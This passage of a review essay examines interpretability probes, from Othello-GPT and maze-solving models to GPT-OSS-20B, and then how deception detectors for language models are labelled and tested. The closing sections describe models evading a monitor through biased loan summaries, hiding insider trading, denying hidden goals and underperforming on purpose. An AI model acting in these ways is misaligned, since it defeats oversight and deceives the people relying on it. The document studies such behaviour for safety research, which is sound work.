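Spies and colleagues then switched features on or off and checked whether the network took the path that would be correct in the altered maze. A missing connection has no semicolon of its own, so they made the change at every semicolon. Adding a connection generally worked better than removing one. They suggest that the networks rely more on the presence of connections than on their absence. Another possible explanation is that after a connection's feature is switched off, later layers can read the connection again from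 the original tokens, which still list it.

Stan's results are weak evidence for this difference. Every attempt to remove a connection failed, but only because the tests used mazes with an extra connection. These were longer than the mazes Stan had trained on, and it couldn't solve them even without an edit. Adding a connection worked in 35 per cent of cases, which is low but surprising, because Stan failed when it received the extra connection as text. It could use more connections than it had seen in training as long as the list itself did not get longer.

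### A world model or many local rules

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a readable board. Some describe it as a world model, an internal representation of the game that the network uses to choose its moves. Others think the network applies many narrow rules, each covering a few squares, which together produce the readable board.

Neither side thinks Othello-GPT has memorised its games. Li and colleagues tested for memorisation by removing from the training data every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The retrained network made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time on ordinary games. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses this result to argue that the network can't be relying on a look-up table. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and treats the network as having learned a hidden model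 of the rules and the board. But local rules would also work after an unfamiliar opening, so the experiment isn't evidence against them.

In the first editing experiments, Li and colleagues made some edits that produced boards no legal game could reach, and the network's predictions still matched those boards, with 0.06 errors on average. A rule that checks three squares in a line would also handle such boards correctly, because it ignores the rest of the board.

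*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin et al., 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the network uses local rules. One rule, found in a single neuron, applies when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The neuron then pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Its output doesn't depend on who owned the discs before the move, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other neurons have to correct it.

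In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for such rules by training a small decision tree for each neuron. The tree predicted the neuron's activation from the contents of the board, the last move and the discs that move had turned, using at most four tests in a row. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, 913 of 2,048 neurons had more than 70 per cent of the variation in their activation explained by their own tree.

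A typical tree describes a pattern that makes a move legal, such as an empty square followed by one of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. To test these descriptions, Singh and colleagues set the neurons for one pattern to zero and checked the move's probability, both on boards where that pattern made the move legal and on boards where a different pattern did. The probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4 per cent of cases with the matching pattern and 7.9 per cent of cases with a different one. These figures exclude the 12 squares around the centre, where the results were poorer.

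The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But in about two-thirds of the matching cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways of recognising it. Singh and colleagues mention that their method leaves out the circuits Maar (2025) identified, which carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and do not follow local rules.

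*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* presents the opposing argument. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Their error rates rose to about 3 to 6 per cent when they had to produce two moves in a row.

Yuan and Søgaard then asked whether different models represent the game in the same way. They learned a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how similar the two became. Similarity ranged from 69 to 97 per cent in their results, although the abstract gives up to 99 per cent. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than probes had provided.

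The similarity between the models in this comparison can't show that they had learned a correct board, because they had not yet learned the rules well. After training on only 20,000 games, about 27 to 38 per cent of the moves they predicted on the synthetic games were illegal. Two models could also resemble each other because both keep track of how many moves have been played, or because both have learned the same local rules.

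The two views may be compatible, because local rules in the later layers may depend on a representation of the whole board. Singh and colleagues trained decision trees that take the contents of the board as input. The trees worked about as well when this information came from probes on the network's activations. This fits a process in which the network first works out the board and then looks for patterns on it.

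How the network works out the board is still disputed. A person would replay the game one move at a time, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as moves to do that. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so the network has to combine information from many moves at once. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought it plausible that a large set of local rules is close to the best this architecture can do. If so, finding local rules would not show that the network had failed to learn a better method.

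The network may not always use its internal board, which matters to anyone who wants to probe or edit it. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which their probes first got all 64 squares right with the layer at which the network first had the correct set of legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end. With few empty squares left, most of them legal moves, the network may not need the whole board. Edits still worked in the second half of the game, leaving 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit, so the board still influenced the predictions even when the network had a quicker way to reach them.

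### Clean targets without spatial positions

Othello-GPT provides good probing targets even though no part of the network corresponds to a square. A program supplies the labels, the last token's vector encodes the board, and the rules of the game determine exactly which moves should become legal after an edit. This test is better than Sokoban's in one respect, because the researcher can check all the predicted moves without designing a level with two routes. A clean target therefore doesn't require one position per square, at least when the world has 64 squares with three possible contents each and the network has trained on nothing else.

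Without those positions, researchers have to do more of the work themselves. The layout of the Sokoban network suggests where to look, but Li and colleagues had to guess that the Othello network represented the board, and the labels they first chose gave a misleading picture of how it did so. Lee and colleagues note that their probe has the same limitation, because its users must know in advance what structure to look for.

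## A language model navigating a grid written as text

Othello-GPT and the maze transformers were trained only on their own games, whereas a general-purpose language model is trained on many kinds of text and may not have seen a particular maze before it appears in the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) probed such a model while it navigated mazes, which makes their study the closest available comparison with the Sokoban agents.

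### One token for every square

The model is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The prompt shows the whole maze as rows of symbols, with # for a wall, an underscore for an open square, A for the agent and G for the goal. Numbers label the rows and columns, and each square is exactly one token. The model outputs one move, a program updates the maze, and the model receives the updated maze. The grids range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open rooms to dense mazes without loops.

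The labels are as exact as in Sokoban, because a program can read what is on each square and calculate the shortest path. Researchers can also test the prediction that moving the goal in the model's representation should change its next move. It is difficult to know where to look for that representation, because although every square has its own token, the model outputs its move many tokens later and can attend back to any part of the grid until then.

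On average, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves were optimal in the smallest mazes and 78.7 per cent in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, but when Arghal and colleagues added a key with no door to open, 75 per cent of the model's mistaken moves took it towards the key. They suspect it had learned from its training text that keys matter in games, an association that a Sokoban agent trained from scratch does not have.

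### A blurred map

Arghal and colleagues looked for the map in three tokens at the end of the prompt, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. These tokens come after the grid, so their vectors can hold information about all of it. They also probed similar tokens after the model's reasoning, just before its answer. They tried three layers and took most of their results from the middle one, layer 15.

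The probe takes an activation vector and the coordinates of one square, and predicts whether that square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A fifth label, padding, covers squares outside the smaller mazes. Applying the probe to every square gives a map. The researchers trained a linear version and a multilayer version with 1,024 hidden units.

The conference poster by Arghal and colleagues gives results for each maze size. Recall is the share of real goal squares that the multilayer probe labels "goal". Precision is the share of squares labelled "goal" that are the goal. All figures are percentages.

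| Maze | Multilayer accuracy | Linear accuracy | Goal recall | Goal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 72.4 | 20.3 | 99 | 30 |
| 9 by 9 | 69.4 | 28.7 | 93 | 18 |
| 11 by 11 | 74.7 | 31.6 | 83 | 15 |
| 13 by 13 | 70.7 | 27.6 | 94 | 9 |
| 15 by 15 | 69.0 | 39.1 | 87 | 7 |

The paper gives slightly different figures for 11-by-11 mazes, 75.7 per cent for the multilayer probe and 39.1 per cent for the linear one, but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

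The probe's high recall and low precision mean that it marks a patch of squares around the goal. In the largest mazes, where recall is 87 per cent and precision is 7 per cent, it labels about 12 squares per maze as "goal". The results for the agent's square are similar.

Some of this blur probably comes from how the researchers trained the probe. A maze has one goal and dozens of walls, so they repeated the rarer labels until all were equally common in the training data. This trains the probe to predict "goal" even for cells that have only a small chance of containing it.

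The rest of the imprecision is harder to explain away. When Arghal and colleagues picked only the most likely square for the agent and for the goal, they found the exact square about 80 per cent of the time in the smallest mazes but at most about half the time in larger ones. The average error stayed below two steps even in 15-by-15 mazes, so the activations contain approximate locations.

The map was harder to decode after the model had reasoned. In 11-by-11 mazes, the multilayer probe's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent. Recall fell from 85 to 55 per cent for the agent and from 83 to 56 per cent for the goal, but stayed at 68 per cent for walls. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the activations shift from describing the maze to selecting the next move. This is plausible because by then the model has usually settled on a move in its written reasoning and has less use for the map.

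### Why the linear probe could not succeed

Because of the form of the probe's input, the gap between the two probes would appear even if the model's representation of the maze were perfectly linear. This argument is not in the paper by Arghal and colleagues, who take the gap as a sign that the representation is nonlinear.

For each label, a linear probe computes the score

score = *w*·*h* + *ax* + *by* + *d*

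where *h* is the activation vector and *x* and *y* are the coordinates of the square. While the probe works through one maze, *h* stays the same, so *w*·*h* + *d* is a constant. The score is therefore a flat, sloping surface over the board, and each label wins where its surface is highest. The region where a label wins is always convex, meaning that a straight line between two squares in the region never leaves it. Scattered walls do not form such a region. Even the outer wall is impossible to label correctly, because a probe that answers "wall" at all four corners must answer "wall" everywhere.

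This part of the argument assumes that the coordinates enter as two plain numbers, as Arghal and colleagues write them. Rescaling the numbers would not help. A separate input for each row and column would allow other shapes, but a more basic problem would remain.

In any linear probe of this kind, the activations and the square contribute to the score separately. Subtract the "agent" score from the "goal" score and write the result for a square *s* as *K* + *D*(*s*), where *K* depends only on the activations and *D*(*s*) only on the square. Suppose the agent is on square *p* and the goal is on square *q*. To label both correctly, the probe needs

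*K* + *D*(*q*) > 0 and *K* + *D*(*p*) < 0

so *D*(*q*) must be greater than *D*(*p*). Now swap the agent and the goal. The activations change, which gives a new constant *K*′, but *D* stays the same. The probe now needs

*K*′ + *D*(*p*) > 0 and *K*′ + *D*(*q*) < 0

so *D*(*p*) must be greater than *D*(*q*), which is a contradiction. The probe must get at least one of these four labels wrong, whatever the network represents. The same reasoning applies to a wall and an open square that change places.

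This probe would fail even if a network had a separate linear direction for every combination of square and label, as Othello-GPT does. The multilayer probe can succeed because its hidden units combine the activations with the coordinates, which lets it look up the right square. Its advantage may therefore come from the lookup rather than from how the model stores the map.

The linear probe's scores also seem to reflect a failure of the probe more than they measure the network. The example mazes in the prompts have a wall around the edge. In a 7-by-7 maze, that wall takes up 24 of the 49 squares, so a probe that always answered "wall" would be right at least 49 per cent of the time, compared with 20.3 per cent for the linear probe.

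Another experiment by Arghal and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained probes to predict the length of the shortest path to the goal, a single number for the whole maze that requires no coordinates in the input. The linear probe explained 42 per cent of the variation before reasoning and 47 per cent after, while the multilayer probe explained 40 and 36 per cent. The multilayer probe had a slightly smaller average error before reasoning, 3.16 steps against 3.40, but there was no longer a large gap between the two probes.

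### Fairer tests of a linear map

The simplest remedy is to train separate linear weights for each square, as Nanda and colleagues did for Othello. Each GPT-OSS-20B activation vector has 2,880 numbers, so four labels on an 11-by-11 maze would need about 1.4 million weights. The multilayer probe has nearly 3 million if it reads one vector at a time.

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied a linear readout for each square to the same model at the last token of the prompt. The mazes were 5 by 5, and the agent could see only the four squares next to it, so the map held only what it had discovered so far. The readout labelled 96.3 per cent of squares correctly as free, blocked or not yet seen, and got the whole map right 72.2 per cent of the time. The baseline labelled about 61 per cent of squares correctly and never got a whole map right. If the readout's errors had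 been independent across squares, only about 39 per cent of maps would have been perfect, so the errors must have been concentrated in a minority of maps.

This is good evidence that GPT-OSS-20B can hold a linearly readable map in a single vector. It doesn't show whether the model can do so for larger mazes, where one vector has to hold up to nine times as many squares and the labels are different. Researchers could test this by running the same kind of probe on the activations that Arghal and colleagues released with their trained probes.

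A bilinear probe, like those used for Othello and chess, would be another fair test, because it can read out the contents of a chosen square while remaining linear in the activations.

The third option is to probe the tokens of the grid itself, which are the nearest equivalent of the positions in a Sokoban agent. Decoding "wall" from a wall token with a 1x1 probe would prove little, because the token is already the symbol for a wall. A better target would be something the symbol doesn't show, such as whether the agent will later step on the square. However, each token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so if the goal is in the bottom row, the vectors for the top row cannot reflect where it is.

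The multilayer probe also needs a control, which would be a multilayer probe given only the coordinates. That probe could still learn that the outermost squares are always walls. Comparing its accuracy with the 69 to 75 per cent in the table would show how much the activations add.

### Whether the model acts on the map

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model's moves fit its internal map by calculating the best moves on the map they had decoded. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with 86.9 per cent in the real maze. The decoded map therefore predicted the model's behaviour less well than the maze given in the prompt did.

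Of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze. This may be true, but a map with random errors would also make some wrong moves right. In an open room with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so a wrong move will often be right for a misplaced goal by chance. In the densest mazes, where fewer moves are optimal, the share was only 37.4 per cent. A fair comparison would shift the agent and goal on the real map by random errors of the same size.

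They also considered the 3, 5 or 10 most likely locations for the agent and the goal. The model's moves then fitted the decoded maps better than they did the real maze. But if a move counts as optimal when it suits any candidate, adding candidates can never lower the score and may raise it.

Activation patching is a more direct test. The researchers used pairs of 7-by-7 mazes that differed in the location of the agent or the goal and shared no optimal move. They copied activations from one maze's run into the other's at the grid tokens, only the tokens that differed, or the tokens they had probed before and after reasoning. In 456 runs that patched a single layer, the model's chosen move never changed.

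Patching all layers at once did change the move, but, according to the main text, only at the grid tokens or at the token immediately before the action. Neither result locates the model's map. Information about the maze reaches later tokens only through the vectors at the grid tokens, so replacing those vectors in every layer is much like giving the model a different maze. The vector at the token before the action determines the next word, so replacing it in every layer replaces the answer.

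The probes could read an approximate map from the three tokens at layer 15, but replacing the activations there did not redirect the model. One explanation is that the map at these tokens is a copy and the model gets details from the grid itself. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is spread across layers, which would also explain the result. In Sokoban, by contrast, Bush and colleagues could change the route by editing one layer.

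Luo and colleagues found a similar gap between what can be read from a model's activations and what the model does. They trained a linear readout to predict how far each of the four possible moves would leave the agent from the goal, according to the map it had seen so far. For GPT-OSS-20B, the readout picked a best move in 99.7 per cent of states, while the model chose one in only 62.3 per cent. In nearly all the states where the model chose a worse move, its activations therefore still contained enough information for a linear readout to find a best one.

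Steering along the readout's own direction had little consistent effect on the model's choice. Luo and colleagues then compared pairs of prompts that differed in whether one square was blocked. They fitted a linear map that predicts the change in activations from the change in distances to the goal, and used it to calculate their edits. These edits shifted the model's preferences more reliably, especially in later layers. The best direction for reading a concept can evidently differ from the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. Similarly, the probes in Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban agent gave weight to channels that did not carry the plan.

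With these edits, GPT-OSS-20B solved 64 of 100 test mazes instead of 58, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, solved 30 instead of 14.

### Decoding a list of moves

Arghal and colleagues also looked for the model's plan. They trained a small transformer to predict the next ten moves from the activations at the same three tokens. It predicts all ten at once so that it can't base later predictions on earlier ones. Otherwise, after predicting three moves to the right, it could easily predict a fourth even if the activations held no information about that move.

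The best probe, which had two layers, predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time from activations after reasoning and 41.5 per cent from activations before it. For longer sequences, it did better with activations from before reasoning, getting the first five moves exactly right in 7.3 per cent of test cases, or about 22 of 300. Arghal and colleagues infer that reasoning makes the next move clearer but the longer plan less clear.

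Random guessing would predict all five moves correctly 0.1 per cent of the time, but this is a weak baseline because routes through a maze are far from random. An agent that has just moved right often moves right again and rarely turns back. A better baseline would be a decoder that learns such patterns from the training routes without seeing any activations.

The researchers varied the decoder's size to check whether it was solving the maze itself, and found that four layers did no better overall than two. They argue that if the decoder were doing the planning, a larger one should do better. But the larger decoder might also have failed to improve because it overfitted, as there were only 3,000 training routes.

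Looking for the plan as a list of moves may be the wrong approach, as it was for Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent. A square-level probe of GPT-OSS-20B would predict the direction in which the agent will next leave each square, using labels from the finished route.

### The same space in different words

A grid of symbols is one way to describe a space in text, but not always the easiest for a model to use. In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) gave Llama models a 5-by-5 grid without obstacles in six formats, including coordinates, a grid of symbols and prose. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 66 per cent of trials with coordinates and 30 per cent with the symbol grid. The symbol grid gives every square its own place in the text, but this did not help the model, even though a similar arrangement inside a network seems to help Sokoban agents.

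Martorell then used linear regression on each layer's activations to predict whether each of the 25 squares held the agent and whether it held the goal, for a total of 50 yes-or-no values. This avoids the problem with Arghal and colleagues' linear probe, because every square has its own weights. The predictions were better than a shuffled control in every layer and format, so some of the map was linearly readable here too.

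The readouts transferred poorly between formats. A readout trained on coordinates did much worse on prose or symbol grids, though performance dropped less between two versions of the same kind of description. No single unit tracked the same square across all six formats, but 448 units correlated with the agent's horizontal coordinate in every format and 258 with its vertical one. The model seems to have a few general signals for location alongside many that depend on the wording. A readout trained on one format may rely on features that reflect the text more than the space.

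Ablation did not identify a group of units that the model depended on. Martorell found 286 units whose activity correlated with choosing a correct move in all six formats. Silencing them reduced success from 59 to 55 per cent. Success was 62 per cent when he silenced the units that correlated with location. In one coordinate format, 59.7 per cent of all units were linked to correct moves, and the model stopped producing coherent actions when he tried to silence them all.

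Shorter descriptions give cleaner codes, but it is less clear what those codes represent. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and read its activations at the final token before the full stop. Linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly. But the sentence names the relation, so a probe could succeed by detecting the word "above" even if the model had no representation of space.

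The researchers then looked at the geometry of the model's activations for stronger evidence that it represents space. If it does, the directions for "above" and "right" should add up to the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". In the full activation space, the match was modest, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40, where 1 means the same direction. It rose to 0.99 after they reduced the activations to a few dimensions that captured the differences between relations. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because vectors have much less room to differ in so few dimensions.

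Tehenan and colleagues also steered the model towards each relation and asked it where the object was. It gave the intended answer in 74.3 per cent of 600 trials, ranging from 100 per cent for "above", "below" and "left" to 5 per cent for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but that does not explain why "behind", a single word, did worst. Steering may also have made the model more likely to produce a particular word. A better test would describe three objects, move one in the model's representation, and ask about a relation the text does not mention.

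In the more recent *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), linear probes for spatial variables explained at most 37 to 40 per cent of the variation, and the features for one kind of task overlapped little with those for another. But patching the middle layers reliably changed the models' answers, whereas the single-layer patches in GPT-OSS-20B did not. The failure of those patches may therefore be specific to that task or model.

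*Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) had eight text-only models draw on a 6-by-6 grid, and trained probes to predict each model's average drawing from its activations before it began. As a control, it refitted each model's probe to the other models' drawings to isolate what was specific to that model. The probes explained none of the variation in the model-specific part of the drawings. A probe that appears to find a model's plan for a drawing may therefore have found only what the prompt would suggest to any model.

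### Language models that learn to play

GPT-OSS-20B differs from the Sokoban agents in its training as well as its input. The agents were trained on one game for hundreds of millions of steps or more, which favoured developing an efficient internal code for its squares. Researchers could separate the effects of training and input by probing a language model trained on a grid game with reinforcement learning.

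*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) provides suitable models, with published code and checkpoints. These language models have between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters and were trained on text versions of Sokoban, Sudoku and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling through holes. Training began with examples and continued with reinforcement learning. The Sokoban boards measure 6 by 6, and the program that labels box directions for a convolutional agent would work on them without changes. If clear square-level concepts appeared after this training, that would mean practice at the game matters more than a spatial architecture.

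Language models can also be trained on example solutions. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) describes linear probes on language models fine-tuned on valid plans. The probes predict facts about the current state and whether an action is allowed, and a program can compute both labels exactly. However, such models learn from finished plans, not from the consequences of their own moves.

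Model size may also matter. In Martorell's tests, the Llama models with 70 and 90 billion parameters reached the goal in more than 74 per cent of trials in every format, while the smallest models did little better than chance in most formats. However, he probed only the 8-billion-parameter model. Arghal and colleagues probed a single 20-billion-parameter model, set to a low level of reasoning effort, so their finding of a blurred map may not apply to stronger models.

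## Why language-model concepts often lack a correct label

When researchers probed GPT-OSS-20B in mazes, they had trouble finding out where the model stored its map and whether it used the map. But they always knew the correct labels, because a program could compute what was on every square. No such program exists for many of the concepts that people most want to find in language models, such as whether a model believes what it writes or is trying to deceive the reader.

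Two researchers can read the same transcript and disagree about whether a language model is trying to deceive, because they must also decide what the model believes and wants. In Sokoban, the record of an episode shows whether a box later leaves a given square to the left, so researchers with that record will agree on the answer even if they disagree about whether the agent plans.

### What counts as deception

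Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a shortage of clearly labelled examples is the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something, and contrast it with simpler kinds. A stick insect's body misleads predators, but the insect can't do otherwise. A dog that whines to go out when it really wants to play may have learned only that whining opens the door. Only a poker player's bluff is strategic, because the player bluffs to change what the opponent believes.

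A transcript often doesn't show whether a model planned to conceal something or acted out of habit. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. The training rewarded a bias towards certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to write more critically about applicants from the disfavoured countries, which got past the monitor. As Smith and colleagues point out, it may have planned to conceal its use of nationality, or it may have picked up a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly. To find out, a researcher would have to change the situation, for example by telling the model that there is no monitor and checking whether the summaries change.

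The correct label can also depend on how the concept is defined. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a part. Under this definition, a model told to play a flat-earther lies when it answers that the Earth is flat. That answer may not be strategic deception, because the model may only be following the instruction. They chose the broader definition because the reader sees the same false claim either way.

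It is also hard to establish what a language model believes. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. You can often guess an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if you know the other two. You can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, so you can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain. You can also notice when a person's actions contradict their words, but a chat model only produces words. When it contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement to take as its belief.

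### Labels taken from the text

One way to get a label is to put a fact in the prompt and label any answer that contradicts it as dishonest. The MASK benchmark, which measures how honest models are, contains such prompts. In one, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House, after an incident that nobody else knows about. The President asks whether the documents are secure.

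Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, replied that they were, which MASK would label dishonest. But the model also described the agent's rigid posture and unwavering expression, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it to guess the job of whoever would write such a prompt, it very often named a researcher or engineer working on AI, but it rarely did so for prompts from real users. So the model can recognise the scenario as artificial when asked, although this doesn't show that it did so while replying. MASK's designers meant it mainly to measure a model's overall tendency to lie, but other researchers have used it to evaluate deception detectors, which requires a correct label for each reply.

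A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is honest. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, it claimed to be Qwen. It usually maintained this under questioning, unless they gave it convincing evidence or used something close to a jailbreak. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it return to its real identity. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed the model's belief about itself, but they note that a persistently lying model would resist questioning in the same way.

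### Two concepts with the same labels

Researchers began with the truth of simple statements, which can be labelled much more reliably than deception. Marks and Tegmark trained linear probes on true and false sentences, including ones about the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words. They found directions for truth that carried over to other topics and sentence structures, according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). But Levinstein and Herrmann found that other probes, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones, according to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026).

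A probe trained to separate true statements such as "Paris is in France" from false ones such as "Paris is in Spain" could instead detect whether the city and the country belong together. It would then mark "Paris is not in France" as true. This could happen even if every training label were correct, because that concept fits the labels as well as truth does.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which two concepts match perfectly in one setting and are opposites in another. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

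| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The labels for the secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical in conversations with allies and opposite in conversations with rivals. If a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, the data do not determine which of the two the probe learns.

The usual score for such probes is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random example with the label above a random example without it. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe ranks every pair wrongly. When two conversations with rivals have different secret bits, a probe that ranks them correctly for the secret bit ranks them wrongly for the prescribed answer, and vice versa. The probe's scores for the two labels on these conversations must therefore add up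 to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it gave every rival the wrong answer. A probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for the secret bit in conversations with rivals, but a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The secret bit was still linearly readable, so the first probe's low score does not by itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

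The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two concepts may not explain all of the improvement. The secret bit is also in the prompt, so the probe may have only read a copy of it. When the model had to infer the bit instead, Jayabahu could not get any model to deceive reliably.

The labels for deception probes are ambiguous in the same way. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe on true scientific statements, each preceded by an instruction to be honest or dishonest. They tested it on strategic deception, including a simulated trader that hides its insider trading from its boss. Jayabahu gives their scores as 0.96 to 0.999. These scores suggest that the probe learned something useful. But the training statements were the same under both instructions, so a probe could also fit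 the labels by detecting which instruction the model had received.

von Klinski and colleagues tested this probe and others on 8,916 answers from three models. Each question has a true answer, which the model gave as an ordinary assistant, and a false one, which it gave while playing a character such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. A probe could tell these apart just by recognising the prompt for the character. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt.

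Another test checks whether the probe tracks truth or obedience. The prompt is an instruction to compute 7 + 6 and answer in square brackets. To pass, the probe must rank "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, above "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

The table gives some of the scores for Llama 3.3 70B. The role-play probe, also from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, was trained on stories in which a character has a reason to lie or tell the truth. The follow-up probe, from *Did you lie?* (2026), reads the activations at the model's answer when someone asks the model whether it has just lied.

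| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed honesty | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truth of simple statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two of the probes fell below chance once both answers followed the same prompt. On the obedience test, all four earlier probes in the table tended to rank the wrong answer as more truthful. This suggests they had partly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, which usually goes together with honesty in an assistant.

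Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on simple facts and on questions where the prompt instructs the model to answer wrongly. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because these questions separate truth from obedience. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. But other confounding concepts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe did almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

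More varied training data can help with other confounders too. Kumar (2026) found in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that probes with scores above 0.96 on clean benchmarks did badly when conditions changed. Probes trained on text in several styles scored between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from their training data.

### Deception with and without an instruction

Ordinary assistants have seldom deceived in experiments, so researchers often instruct them to deceive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) shows how this can make a detector's overall score misleading. Its lie detector scored 0.98 overall on Llama-3.3-70B, but only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive test responses came without an instruction to deceive. On these, two versions of the detector scored 0.72 and 0.53. Scores for instructed deception, including those for a smaller model, ranged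 from 0.90 to 1.00.

Poor performance on unprompted cases barely lowers the overall score because they make up only 4 per cent of the total. A detector that scored 1.00 on instructed deception and 0.53 on unprompted cases would still average 0.98.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, had more success with Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to invent or leave out information, while others only gave it a reason to. The best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. A probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception. Distinguishing fabrication from omission was much harder. A probe trained on instructed examples recognised 16.4 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3 per cent of omissions.

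Luikham took the labels for instructed deception from the instructions, and those for spontaneous deception from another language model, GPT-4.1 Mini, which judged the responses. In a check on 120 responses, this judge agreed with a person 85 per cent of the time on fabrication and 82 per cent on omission. A probe that predicts the judge's labels well may therefore have learned some of its mistakes.

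These two studies used different scenarios, models and probes, so it isn't clear why instructed deception was a much better guide in one than in the other. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe built on Qwen could detect deception in two other model families, and that probes also worked across languages and ways of eliciting lies. The transfer between families was more fragile after controlling for prompt length.

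*Telling FIBS* (2026) provides some of the strongest evidence in favour of lie probes. Its probes were trained only on falsehoods about the context, but they also detected falsehoods that models produced about themselves. They scored at least 0.98 on politically motivated falsehoods for every model except the smallest, but only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform in mathematics.

In another test, models denied having a hidden goal. With a threshold that gave 2 per cent false alarms, the probes flagged 94 per cent of the false denials in an "enterprise tier" version of the scenario, but only 2 per cent of the denials in a "free tier" version. The probes may have missed lies in the free-tier version, or the models may not have represented their denials as false there. Telling which happened would require a correct label for what the model believed, which is what the probe was supposed to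 provide.

### Planting a belief or an objective

If a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can label a response as deceptive when the reasoning contains an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models. But every response labeled deceptive would come with words about deception, and a probe could learn to detect those words. The method would also label a response "honest" if the model deceived without writing about it.

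Another approach is to train the model on claims the researcher has chosen in advance. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other texts that present a false claim as true, and the researcher trains the target model on them. The researcher then takes the labels from the list of claims used in training, but the model may not believe those claims.

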